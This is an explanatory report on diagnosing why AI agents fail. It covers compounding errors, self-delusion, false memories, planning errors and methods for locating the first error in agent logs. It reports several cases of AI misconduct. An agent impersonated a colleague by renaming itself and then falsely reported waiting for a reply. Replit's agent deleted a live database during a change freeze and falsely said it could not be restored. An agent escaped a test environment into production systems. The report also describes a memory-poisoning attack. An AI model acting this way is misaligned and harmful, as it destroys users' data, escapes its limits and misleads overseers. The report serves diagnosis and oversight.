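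The calculation changes if the expert can recover from a mistake. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most *u* to the cost of the task if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error rate in the situations the system itself gets into. With *u* = 3 and the same figures as before, that is 0.3. Their training method, DAgger, aims to lower this error rate. It lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data.

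Foster, Block and Misra (2024) dispute how often quadratic growth arises. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, they prove that the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's need grow no faster than linearly with the length of the task. Their proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner applies one rule at every step and can represent the expert's rule, and training uses a logarithmic loss. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their imitators did no worse on longer tasks when rewards were scaled to the task's length.

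Robots face a harder case, because their actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint, and a learner can come close to the expert's action without matching it exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that if the learner's action is a smooth, fixed function of the current state, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. In the proof, the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which of two possible systems it is controlling, and the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. In their simulation, every learned policy ended up doing worse than sending no commands at all. Policies that committed to several actions at a time did better than those that chose one at a time. According to the theory, demonstrations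 that cover a wider range of situations should also help. The purchasing agent chooses among words and tool calls, which are discrete, so the milder theory probably fits it better.

Compounding makes other errors look like generalisation failures. The crash happens in an unfamiliar state, so an out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm, and "generalisation failure" is the correct label for those last steps. But the first error may have happened on a familiar stretch of road, because of an ordinary slip, a hallucination or a sticker put on a sign. To find out where the shift to unfamiliar states came from, an investigator needs the observation, the action and a familiarity score for every step. The system probably caused the shift itself if the inputs looked familiar until after the first wrong action, but if they looked unfamiliar earlier, the shift came from outside.

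A stronger check is to restart the run just before the first wrong action, substitute the right one and see whether the later errors disappear. The restart has to restore the environment as well as the agent, since resetting an agent's memory does not reverse a payment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves matching checkpoints of an agent's context and the environment it controls. They built it for recovery, but such checkpoints would also be useful for diagnosis.

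### Self-delusion

An agent's past actions also become part of its evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the danger with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show the expert's choice and the result, but not what the expert knew. In these records, every opened box contains the prize. When the model plays, it has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the correct probability is one half.

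The mistake is in how the model updates. Write *θ* for the prize's location and *a* for the choice. For someone watching the expert, the right update is

*P*(*θ* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *θ*) *P*(*θ*)

because the expert's choice carries information about *θ*. A choice that the model made without knowing *θ* carries none. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's own actions as interventions, which they write as do(*a*), and the update becomes *P*(*θ* | do(*a*)) = *P*(*θ*). The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, just not from having opened it.

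Their second example is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 20% for each arm being the best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. It should lower its probability for arm 3 to about 8%. If it counts the pull as though the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33% despite the loss. In three runs of twenty pulls with this mistake, the model tended to repeat its earlier choices, and in two of them it settled on a wrong arm. In three runs that treated pulls as interventions, it moved towards the best arm every time.

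The effect hardly matters when the observations reveal the hidden facts anyway, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) predicts large delusions when the expert is consistent and the environment is noisy, because the expert's actions then carry most of the information. According to *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), further training on the correct distribution removes the delusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives an example of a related fault in driving, where an imitator sees its own dashboard. In the demonstrations, a lit brake light often precedes more braking, so the imitator may learn to brake because its brake light is on.

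Language models also read their own output. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Even the largest models got worse, and the length of the conversation was not the cause, because they were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning, which may be why.

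#### Invented facts in memory

Ignoring past answers does not help an agent that has to look things up in its own notes. Suppose the purchasing agent cannot find a new supplier's account number, makes one up and pays. It then saves a note that it paid the supplier at that account. Next month it searches its memory, finds the note and pays the same account again. Unlike the first payment, which had no support, the second matches a record that the agent copied faithfully, so a checker that only compares the second payment with the agent's history will pass it. Lin and colleagues classify this as a hallucination of memory, in which an agent assumes that what it stored is accurate and never validates it.

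In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors affect later answers. They tested an assistant that stores facts from long conversations about text and images, and in 133 cases they replaced a correct value in its memory with a plausible wrong one. The assistant then answered the relevant question wrongly 45% of the time, compared with 2% after a harmless edit to the same records, and it cited the false record in 97% of its wrong answers. The false value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the fact had no other source, and by 10 points when it had one. When the same model had to diagnose its own answers, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases.

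Restoring the correct fact is a good test of whether the memory caused the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues did this for 267 wrong answers that followed various planted errors, and 209 became correct. Nearly all the rest were chance errors or also occurred after the harmless edit.

Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory may not be enough, because the agent may derive the same rule again from records of runs that followed it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their direct evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which does not show that one caused the other. They also tested a memory that keeps raw records and discards any rules after each task. It outperformed a memory of stored rules in all nine combinations of three benchmarks and three models, though stored rules could also do harm in ways other than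 error reproduction.

Memory can make all three kinds of error hard to tell apart. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which condense conversations into short statements of fact. Both turned a casual remark about Alice's promotion into an unqualified record that she was an administrator. In one test, the remark was an attacker's lie, and agents reading the record granted every request that the false role would have allowed. In another test, with no attacker, Alice had once been an administrator, but the memory never received the news that she no longer was. An agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other.

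An investigator who finds only the sentence "Alice is an administrator" therefore cannot tell whether the agent invented it, the facts changed or someone planted it. To find out, the investigator needs the original wording, its source and its date, which these products tend to strip out. When Kwon gave three models a reliable staff directory to check as well, wrong grants fell to zero. A second source like this can show that a memory is false, but not how it became so.

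The agent can also leave false evidence outside its memory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. After the renaming, even a fresh look at the list of users would have shown a name that the agent had put there. A useful log therefore records who last changed each thing the agent observed.

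### Plans that look better than they are

Some agents use a learned model to score many possible plans and then carry out the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true value plus an error. Suppose ten plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average the model rates plans correctly. But since the true values are equal, the plan with the highest score is simply the one with the largest error. The average of the largest of *n* such errors is

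∫ *x* · *n* · *φ*(*x*) · *Φ*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

where *φ* is the density of the standard normal distribution, *Φ* is its cumulative distribution and the integral runs over all *x*. For ten plans this comes to about 1.54, for a hundred 2.51 and for a thousand 3.24. A wider search makes the chosen plan look better without making it any better. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

The effect is weaker when the plans differ greatly in true value, because the system then tends to choose the best plan despite the model's errors. It is also weaker when the errors are correlated across plans. If the model overrates all ten plans by the same amount, choosing among them adds nothing to the error.

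This search resembles the one that beat KataGo. An attacker looks for the situation with the largest error, while a planner looks for the plan with the largest sum of true value and error. When plans differ little in true value, the planner can also end up selecting mostly for error. Its choice may then look adversarial, because it is an odd plan that fits a weakness in the model and that ordinary tests would have missed, even though nobody set out to cause the error. This selection also makes a model's average accuracy a poor guide to how well a planner will perform with it, which may help explain why one of Hansen and Wang's planners got worse after its model's predictions improved.

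To recognise this kind of error, the investigator needs the scores of all the plans the agent considered, including those it rejected. The investigator can then run a random sample of them in a simulator and compare the results with the predictions. If the model is right on average about random plans but overrates the chosen ones, selection is the likely cause. If it overrates both equally, the model is biased, perhaps because conditions have changed since training. If the overrating appears only when a particular outside document or object is present, an attack is more plausible. Scoring the winning plan with a second model also helps, but only to the extent that the two models' errors are independent.

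#### Unreachable targets

Some planners imagine a future state and then try to reach it, instead of scoring sequences of actions. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues call these states targets and ask whether the agent could ever reach them (*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, 2025). Let *D* be the number of steps the agent needs to reach a target from its current state. The target is feasible within *τ* steps if *P*(*D* ≤ *τ*) is above zero, and infeasible otherwise.

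Their main test is a grid game in which the agent must avoid lava and collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. Some imagined targets can never be reached because they are not states of the game, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others are real states that the agent cannot reach from its current state. The agent cannot put the sword down, so once it has picked it up, it cannot reach any state without the sword, including the one it just left.

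A planner typically values a target by adding up the rewards on the way there and the value of what could follow. If the agent never reaches the target, the second part is fictitious, and an impossible target can easily outscore a possible one.

Zhao and colleagues attach a separate evaluator to the planner to reject such targets. The evaluator is a small neural network that learns to predict *D*. After each move from a state *s* to the next state *s′*, it shifts its estimate for the target *g* according to the rule

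*D*(*s*, *g*) ← 1 + *D*(*s′*, *g*)

The evaluator counts zero steps on arrival at the target and infinitely many if the game ends somewhere else. Arrivals stop the estimate for a reachable target from growing indefinitely. If the target is unreachable, each update adds another step and nothing lowers the estimate, so it grows towards infinity. Because the evaluator predicts a distribution over numbers of steps, a planner can read off the chance of arriving in time and reject a target when that chance is close to zero.

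The evaluator could easily acquire the same fault as the planner. The usual training method uses only targets that the agent reached, so it would give the evaluator no examples of impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues took half of the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task and a quarter from the planner's own output.

In the sword game, about 3% of one planner's targets were permanently infeasible and about 5% were out of reach from the current state. These shares are small, but the risk grows for planners that string several targets together. If 8% of targets are infeasible, independently of one another, a chain of five has a 34% chance of containing at least one. With the evaluator, the planner judged feasibility more accurately, chose fewer infeasible targets and did better on levels it had not trained on. A planner that builds chains showed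 similar gains in a second game. A third system, which learns from imagined moves, performed better when it discarded the moves that the evaluator flagged. All the games were small grids, so the results show that the method can work but are weak evidence for how it would perform in robots or software agents.

A planner hallucinates when it treats an impossible target as reachable. If it makes this mistake only on new levels, the error is also a generalisation failure, and an observer might think that the agent had learned the wrong goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes hallucination, the generation of a false belief, from delusion, a false belief that the agent cannot reject. The fix could therefore be to change either the part of the agent that generates targets or the part that checks them.

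An out-of-distribution detector that checked only the target would miss many of these errors, because a state without the sword is familiar but cannot be reached from the agent's current state. The log should therefore record the state in which the agent planned, the target it chose and whether it reached that target.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

So far the investigator has known which action was wrong. A question-answering test usually comes with an answer key, but for an action, the outcome may be the only evidence. Zhao and colleagues designed their sword game partly to avoid this problem, since they could calculate which targets were reachable on a small grid.

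Outcomes are a poor substitute for an answer key. In a hundred pulls of the slot machine in Ortega and colleagues, the expert would on average get these results:

| | Paid out | Did not pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm | 45 | 15 |
| Another arm | 10 | 30 |

A third of the losing pulls were on the best arm, and almost a fifth of the winning pulls were on a worse one. To separate the decision from the luck, one can split the disappointment into two parts:

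best expected result − actual result = (best expected result − expected result of the chosen action) + (expected result of the chosen action − actual result)

The expectations may use only what the agent could have known at the time. The first bracket then measures the error in the decision, and the second measures bad luck. Suppose a player knows which arm is best, pulls it and wins nothing. The decision error is 0 and the bad luck is 0.75, for a total of 0.75. If the player instead pulls another arm and wins 1, the decision error is 0.5 and the bad luck is −0.75, for a total of −0.25. Comparing only the totals would therefore favour the worse decision.

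With payments, too, the outcome may not show whether the decision was sound. If the agent pays the right account and the supplier's bank collapses that afternoon, the decision was sound, but the money may still be gone. If the agent invents an account number and the bank rejects it because the check digits are wrong, nobody loses anything, but the agent has still hallucinated. A list of losses would include only the first payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports one run that reached the correct final answer by a faulty process, and excludes it from its failure statistics. Any study that starts from failures will miss most bad decisions that ended well.

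The same study classifies errors by the information available to the agent, which is a better basis than the outcome. Of 95 failed runs, 25 began with a fabrication, 10 with an observation that the agent misread or dropped, and 40 with a wrong choice despite adequate information. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but that evidence was already there when the error began in only 32 of them. In the other 36, the agent could not have used the evidence at the first step, though it may well be at fault for continuing after the evidence appeared. A language model made these judgements, which had not yet been compared with human ones.

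A reference plan can also be misleading. Many tasks have several correct plans, as Sinha and colleagues note, so an agent may depart from the expected one without making an error.

When there is no reference answer, bad luck can look like any of the three errors. A confident forecast that fails looks like a hallucination, a rare event looks like a distribution shift, and a run of losses looks like sabotage. An attack can also look like bad luck. If a fraudster forges a letter announcing new bank details well enough to deceive a careful clerk, the error is adversarial even though the agent's decision may have been sound on the evidence it had.

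The most useful record here is a snapshot of everything the agent could see when it acted, the options it had, and the probability of success it gave each one. With a good simulator, the investigator can replay the choice from that snapshot many times to average out luck and see whether the alternatives do better. Without a simulator, the investigator can pool past decisions. If payments that the agent rated 99% safe go wrong about 1% of the time, one loss among them is weak evidence of a fault. But a fraudster who targets a single supplier will barely change that average, so the investigator should also check whether the losses cluster around particular payees or senders.

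## Reconstructing the episode and finding the first error

An investigator can judge one decision from a snapshot of everything the agent could see, but rarely knows at the start of a diagnosis which decision to judge. Finding it requires a record of the whole run, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls a trajectory. For each step, the trajectory contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and what the environment returned.

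A good record also lets the investigator replay the run, although a single replay proves little. Language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to a wrong payment in some runs and not in others. Suppose the purchasing agent invents an account number in 5% of replays of a certain step. The chance that 20 replays all come out right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and it takes 59 replays to bring that chance below 5%. An investigator who deletes a suspicious line from the invoice, replays the step once and sees a correct payment has therefore learned almost nothing about whether that line caused the error. It is better to first replay the unaltered step many times to estimate how often the error occurs.

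### What to record

Each gap in the record rules out a particular test later on.

| Record | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model and of the software that writes its prompts | Any replay test, since the investigator may be testing a different system |
| Sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is | Estimating how often the original agent would repeat the error, which the re-elicitation test (asking again in equivalent wordings) relies on |
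| The full input at each step, with the source of each part | Checking whether the evidence supported the output, scoring how familiar the input was, and running the removal test (replaying without a suspected part) |
| The memory as it stood at that step, with the origin and date of each entry | Telling a new invention from a faithful copy of an old one |
| Raw tool returns | Telling a broken tool from a correct result that the agent misread |
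| Every action with its exact arguments, and the state of the environment before it | Restarting the run just before a suspected error |
| The model's reasoning, where the developer exposes it | Seeing whether the agent considered a rule before breaking it |

Recorded tool returns make an episode easy to replay without affecting any real system, because the agent receives the old replies. Once the agent makes a call that it didn't make in the original episode, the log has no reply to return, and from that point on the investigator needs a restored copy of the environment.

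Huo and colleagues advise companies to store trajectories in a structured, searchable form and to keep them at least until the rollout is over. Payment trajectories need to be kept longer, because a supplier may take months to notice a missing payment. The log of a single long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

Even careful logging may not capture the whole run. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that many commercial models do not reveal their reasoning, so the true first error may happen in a hidden step and become visible only later. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* when they compared six agents that search the web and write reports. They could not score Grok's planning errors because its web interface did not show its planning.

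### Causes outside the three labels

An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to hallucination, generalisation or attack. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 170 failed runs, which people had read step by step, and assigned each run one of nine causes. By their percentages, about 45 of the runs, roughly a quarter, failed because the user had not given enough information, no tool existed for the request, a safety filter or access restriction blocked the agent, or a connection failed.

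To check for a broken tool, the investigator can repeat the recorded call outside the agent and compare the result with the original source. If the lookup service returned the wrong account number and the agent copied it, the agent's decision may have been reasonable given the information it had. The software around the model, often called the harness, can also fail. It might cut off the bottom of a long invoice, so that the account number never reaches the model. Comparing the stored invoice with the model's input would reveal this.

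The easiest way to recognise a wrong or incomplete instruction is to give a competent person the task and only the material the agent had. If that person would make the same payment, or would need to ask a question first, the instruction is at least partly to blame. The agent still shares the blame if it invented the missing detail when it could have asked. Missing information caused a third of the failures in Barke and colleagues' retail tasks, where a language model played the customer.

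Sometimes the agent was right and the grader was wrong. The grader may be a test script, another model or an auditor with an outdated list of accounts. Raj and colleagues had the model Claude Opus 4.8 examine 50 failed test runs for defects in the tests, such as a grader that contradicts the instructions. It found 5% of the defective tests on one reading, which rose to 50% after a prompt to search further, with no false alarms either time. A purpose-built auditing method found 83%, but about half of its alarms were false. Automatic checks are therefore a poor substitute for working out the right answer independently of the agent and the grader.

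It is hardest to establish that the model knowingly broke a rule. Suppose the company forbids payments above €10,000 without approval and the agent makes one. The investigator should first check that the rule was in the agent's input at that step. If it was, the investigator can restore a copy of the agent to that moment and ask it whether the payment is allowed. If the copy reliably answers no, but reliably pays when left to continue, the agent is unlikely to have paid because it didn't know the rule. It may still have failed to apply a rule it could recite, so logged reasoning that mentions the rule and gives a reason for setting it aside is better evidence of a knowing violation. Barke and colleagues attributed about 24% of their runs to a failure to follow instructions or a plan, but that category does not separate oversights from deliberate violations.

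Their nine causes also leave out distribution shift and attack. The most common cause, a misinterpreted tool output, could be a hallucination, a generalisation failure or the effect of planted text. This classification helps rule out other causes, but the investigator still has to test for the three labels separately.

### Why the first error matters

Consider a longer run of the purchasing agent:

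- Step 2: it opens the wrong supplier's record.
- Step 3: it notices and opens the right one.
- Step 6: it invents an account number.
- Step 7: it sends the payment.
- Step 8: it saves a note that it has paid the supplier.
- Step 15: it tells the manager that it has settled all invoices.

The manager learns of the problem through the false report at step 15. But that report agrees with the agent's own note, so an investigator who examined only step 15 might find it supported by the evidence. Step 6 is the error to label and fix, since the earlier slip at step 2 did no harm.

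Barke and colleagues call such a step the critical failure. Their annotators marked every failure in a run, then chose the earliest one in the causal chain that the agent did not recover from. They marked 295 failures, nearly seven per run, in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and handles files.

The critical error can also come early. Zhan and colleagues linked each unsupported claim to later claims and actions that seemed to build on it. In the research agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that set off others occurred in the first third of the run. By contrast, an open-source agent from Salesforce made more than 40% of its errors in the last third. The links come from automatic comparisons of meaning, so they are possible dependencies, not proven causes.

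Restarting the run gives stronger evidence. Let *V*ₖ be the chance that the agent completes the task correctly if it restarts from the situation after step *k*. In the example, *V* might be 0.95 at the start, 0.93 after the wrong record and 0.95 again after the agent corrects itself. After the invented number, *V* might fall to 0.10 but not to zero, because the agent could still notice the error before it pays. After an irreversible payment, *V* is zero. The critical error is the step where *V* drops sharply and does not recover.

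Estimating *V* at every step of a 100-step run, with 20 replays each, would take 2,000 replays. A binary search needs only about seven restart points, or 140 replays. The investigator restarts the agent from the middle of the run, looks in the second half if it usually succeeds from there and in the first half if it usually fails, and repeats. Slips that the agent usually corrects barely affect *V*, so they seldom send the search to the wrong half. The method requires a safe copy of the environment. Without one, the investigator has to work from the log alone.

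### Finding the first error in a log

The simplest way to automate finding the first error is to give a language model the whole log and ask it where the run went wrong. Several groups have tried to improve on this method.

#### Generated constraints

Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, turns the question into many small checks. It first converts the log to a standard format. A language model then writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy, basing some on the tool descriptions and company policy and others on the task and the steps so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. For the purchasing agent, the guard might be "this step sends a payment" and the assertion "the account number matches the supplier's record". Code checks constraints on exact values, and a language model checks those that concern meaning.

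AgentRx lists each violation with its step and the evidence for it. A judge model reads this list with the log and picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure. It also uses a checklist of yes-or-no questions to pick one of the nine causes. The table compares these results with those of the same judge working from the log without the extra evidence.

| Failed runs | Median steps | Right step, judge alone | Right step, AgentRx | Right cause, judge alone | Right cause, AgentRx |
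|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 in a simulated shop | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| 42 in cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| 44 of Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| 45 from two older collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

The AgentRx figures come from the best of several configurations, so they somewhat overstate its typical performance. The scores for cloud incidents are high largely because the runs are short, and a random guess among three steps is right a third of the time. On the two sets of long runs, AgentRx still missed the critical step more often than it found it. Three people who labelled the same 30 runs agreed with one another much better, with an average kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But each run took a person 20 to 24 minutes to label.

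In one cloud incident that AgentRx misdiagnosed, a database query failed because its endpoint, the address that receives such queries, had a fault. Most of the violations on the list concerned how the agent had written the query and chosen the cluster, which pointed towards a bad tool call. In a Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, but this block was a symptom that appeared long after the false assumption.

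AgentRx also struggled to recognise failures caused by missing information. In the shop, 13 runs failed because the customer had not said enough. In the configuration that Barke and colleagues broke down by cause, AgentRx never identified this in three attempts at each run, so an investigator who relied on it would have blamed the agent for the user's omission every time. It is hard to write a constraint that detects missing information.

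#### Attribution as search

Raj and colleagues think the main difficulty is that a judge settles on a plausible fault and leaves most of a long log unread. Their method, Continual Search, lets a judge open files as it likes and give a diagnosis, then prompts it three more times to challenge that diagnosis with evidence it has not yet examined. As a control, they asked the judge three times only to reconsider.

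The test used 50 failed runs with a median size of 286,000 tokens, in which people had labelled the first error that had consequences. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the F1 score for identifying the type of failure rose from 0.471 to 0.608, compared with 0.479 in the control. With GPT-5.5 it rose from 0.356 to 0.569, but the control did equally well, so asking again may have been enough for that model. On a separate set of 148 runs, combining four independent diagnoses by majority vote did worse than a single diagnosis and cost more than Continual Search.

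Asking a judge to keep searching helps only if it hasn't yet read everything relevant. On 29 short runs from the simulated shop, GPT-5.5 found the critical step in 9 at first and in 7 after Continual Search. The judge had probably read the whole log already, and the repeated challenges led it to abandon correct answers. Continual Search also gave no improvement on the largest third of the logs in the 50-run set. An investigator should therefore list the files the judge has opened, and stop asking it to search once it has read everything relevant.

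People also need to read the evidence repeatedly in long investigations. In 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Raj and colleagues, investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each new pass they found evidence they had missed before.

#### Behavioural abstractions

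A third approach simplifies the log before any judge reads it. AgentScope, which Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diagnosing with Insights*, turns a run into a graph. Each node holds a short structured summary of one step, covering its purpose, reasoning, action and signals such as the agent's confidence. Edges show which steps depend on which. A language model then checks the graph against "neural invariants", which are conditions that a sound run should meet. One invariant requires each action to match the purpose of the reasoning just before it. AgentScope keeps every violation as a candidate, and a final judge chooses the one that best explains the bad outcome.

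To build a test with known answers, Bi and colleagues took successful runs and inserted errors that made them fail. On the resulting 303 runs, AgentScope found the exact step of the error in 28% to 35% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had the task's solution. Judges that read the raw log found it in 1% to 18%. AgentScope named the right type of failure in 42% to 46% of cases, compared with 18% to 21% for a plain judge.

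The inserted errors came from the same list of ten failure types that the invariants check for, which probably favours AgentScope. Its advantage was smaller on 58 runs from an older collection, Who&When. On those runs, with GPT-5.1 and no solution to consult, a judge that read the log step by step found the exact step of the error slightly more often than AgentScope did (24.1% against 22.4%).

Part of that difference arises because the collections define the right answer differently. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, even if a capable agent might later correct it, whereas AgentScope marks the most damaging one. In the purchasing agent's run, Who&When might mark step 2 and AgentScope step 6, so a correct answer under one definition would be wrong under the other. Scores from different collections are therefore not comparable unless the collections define the target error in the same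 way.

At these levels of accuracy, an automatic diagnosis is best used as a shortlist. On the 303 runs, AgentScope picked a step within three of the correct one about half the time. A person can closely read the chosen step and the three on either side, then test the suspected step with a restart. If the restart changes nothing, they should go back to the full log.

### The agent's own explanation

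An agent's own account of what happened is weak evidence and no substitute for reconstructing the episode, as an incident in July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. During a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the app's live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

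Lemkin questioned the agent, and it produced what looked like a full confession. As Fortune (2025) reported, it admitted running unauthorised commands, said it had panicked when queries came back empty, and called the episode a catastrophic failure on its part. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Statements from the people involved support some of this and contradict the rest:

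| The agent's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It deleted the production database | Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed this publicly |
| It acted during a freeze | SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters, and adds that the platform had no way to enforce a freeze |
| Nobody could restore the database | False: Lemkin restored it |
| It panicked at empty query results | SaaStr repeats this, with "panicked" in quotation marks, but gives no log |

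Fortune described the recovery as manual. Lemkin wrote more specifically, in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), that "the rollback did work", meaning Replit's built-in function for returning to an earlier version. Replit's documentation had stated that a rollback also reverses database changes, according to a passage quoted by The Stack.

Masad wrote that the agent had no access to the proper internal documents, and SaaStr, which had little reason to excuse the agent, lists the same gap among the causes. If they are right, the agent had no support for its false claim that recovery by rollback was impossible, so the claim was a hallucination. Many reports called it a lie, which would require the agent to have known that it was false.

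The cause of the deletion is less clear. SaaStr had not realised that the development version and the live app shared one database, and this was its biggest complaint. The agent may likewise have treated the live database as a test copy. It may have misread the empty results, or a faulty query may have returned them. It may also have had the freeze in its instructions and gone ahead regardless. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the raw query results, the agent's full input when it ran the command, and replays from that point.

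The confession is weak evidence for which explanation is true. It was a new output, written after the event in reply to an upset user, and the agent could well have apologised in similar words in any case. The agent also made a false claim about the rollback after the event, which gives more reason to doubt its account. The model in the memory tests by Jiang and colleagues was similarly poor at diagnosing its own answers.

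An agent's account can still provide useful leads. Replit's agent named the command it said it had run, which an investigator could look for in the server's log. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the database instead of relying on them.

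## Testing for hallucination

Once the investigator has found the step that went wrong, the easiest test for hallucination is to read the log and check whether the agent's evidence supported what it did. More demanding tests rerun the step with reworded input, rerun it many times with the same wording, or examine the model's internal activity. These give clues about why an unsupported output appeared.

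### Checking an action against its evidence

A payment order states very little, so the reader first writes down what it presupposes. Each item should have support in one of the three references that Zhang and colleagues use in MIRAGE-Bench: the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observation. For the payment with the invented number, the list might look like this:

| What the payment presupposes | Where to look | What is there |
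|---|---|---|
| The agent may pay without asking | Task instructions | Payments under €10,000 need no approval |
| Nobody has paid this invoice yet | Interaction history | No earlier payment |
| The company owes this amount | Current observation: the invoice | The same amount |
| The supplier holds this account | Current observation: the supplier's record | A different account number |

Only the last item fails, but one failure is enough. Only the information the agent had received by then counts, as when separating bad decisions from bad luck.

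The check gets harder when two sources disagree. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) fixes three things in advance for its test worlds: the true state of the world, the part of it that the model can see, and a conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence. An investigator also needs a conflict policy, and should write it down before reading the log. The payment that followed the planted text fails the check if the supplier's record takes precedence over anything printed on an invoice, but passes if all text in the input counts equally.

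#### How often agents fail the check

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark by running agents in six test environments, including a simulated software company, and looking for situations in which agents tend to hallucinate. They kept only steps where the input contained enough evidence for a correct decision, and saved the whole input at each of these steps as a snapshot. A model under test produces only the next action from the snapshot, so every model decides on the same evidence.

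One type of snapshot is based on a run in which an agent asked a simulated executive for permission to take some code repositories offline during an inspection. She asked how long the inspection would last. Nothing in the agent's input answered this, but the agent told her it would take one to two weeks. A faithful agent would have admitted that it didn't know, or checked with the person who had set the task.

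A judge model, o4-mini, classifies each case as faithful, hallucinated or incomplete based on the agent's reasoning and action. A case is incomplete if the agent neither invents anything nor recognises the problem, for example when it keeps searching for a field that doesn't exist. The table gives the range of hallucination rates across the eleven models that completed the test.

| Situation at the saved step | Lowest and highest hallucination rate |
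|---|---|
| The user's goal is impossible in this environment | 41% and 65% |
| The history shows the agent repeating itself | 23% and 59% |
| The last action did not have the expected effect | 21% and 56% |
| Someone asks a question that the input does not answer | 32% and 50% |
| The instructions are incomplete or misleading | 20% and 49% |
| The history contains errors that the environment has reported | 19% and 40% |
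| A pop-up advertisement or survey appears | 0% and 15% |

Across all situations, the rates ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. These models are now old, and the rates are not estimates of how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work, because the test uses situations chosen for their difficulty. The pattern of errors is more useful to an investigator. Agents often acted as if the usual next thing had happened. For example, they clicked a button that was missing from the page, or carried on as though a colleague had replied. An investigator should therefore start with the presuppositions that would normally be true.

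#### Letting a model do the checking

A person can check one payment in a few minutes, but a company with thousands of logs will want a model to check them. On 160 cases that people had also labelled, the o4-mini judge agreed with them 76% of the time overall and 79% of the time on the hallucinated actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with them on 90% of the hallucinated actions. These judges were given the step to examine and the kind of mistake to look for. In *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models had to find the hallucinated step in a whole run themselves, and the best one succeeded in only 41% of cases.

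Missing evidence is harder to recognise than contrary evidence. In one part of HalluWorld, Liu and colleagues gave models long logs of command-line work and asked 529 questions about them. The best model, GPT-5.5, was wrong on 0.9% of the questions that asked for a value in the log, but on 23.1% of those where the right answer was that the log did not settle the matter. Most other models did worse on the second kind of question, and the weakest was wrong on 73% of them.

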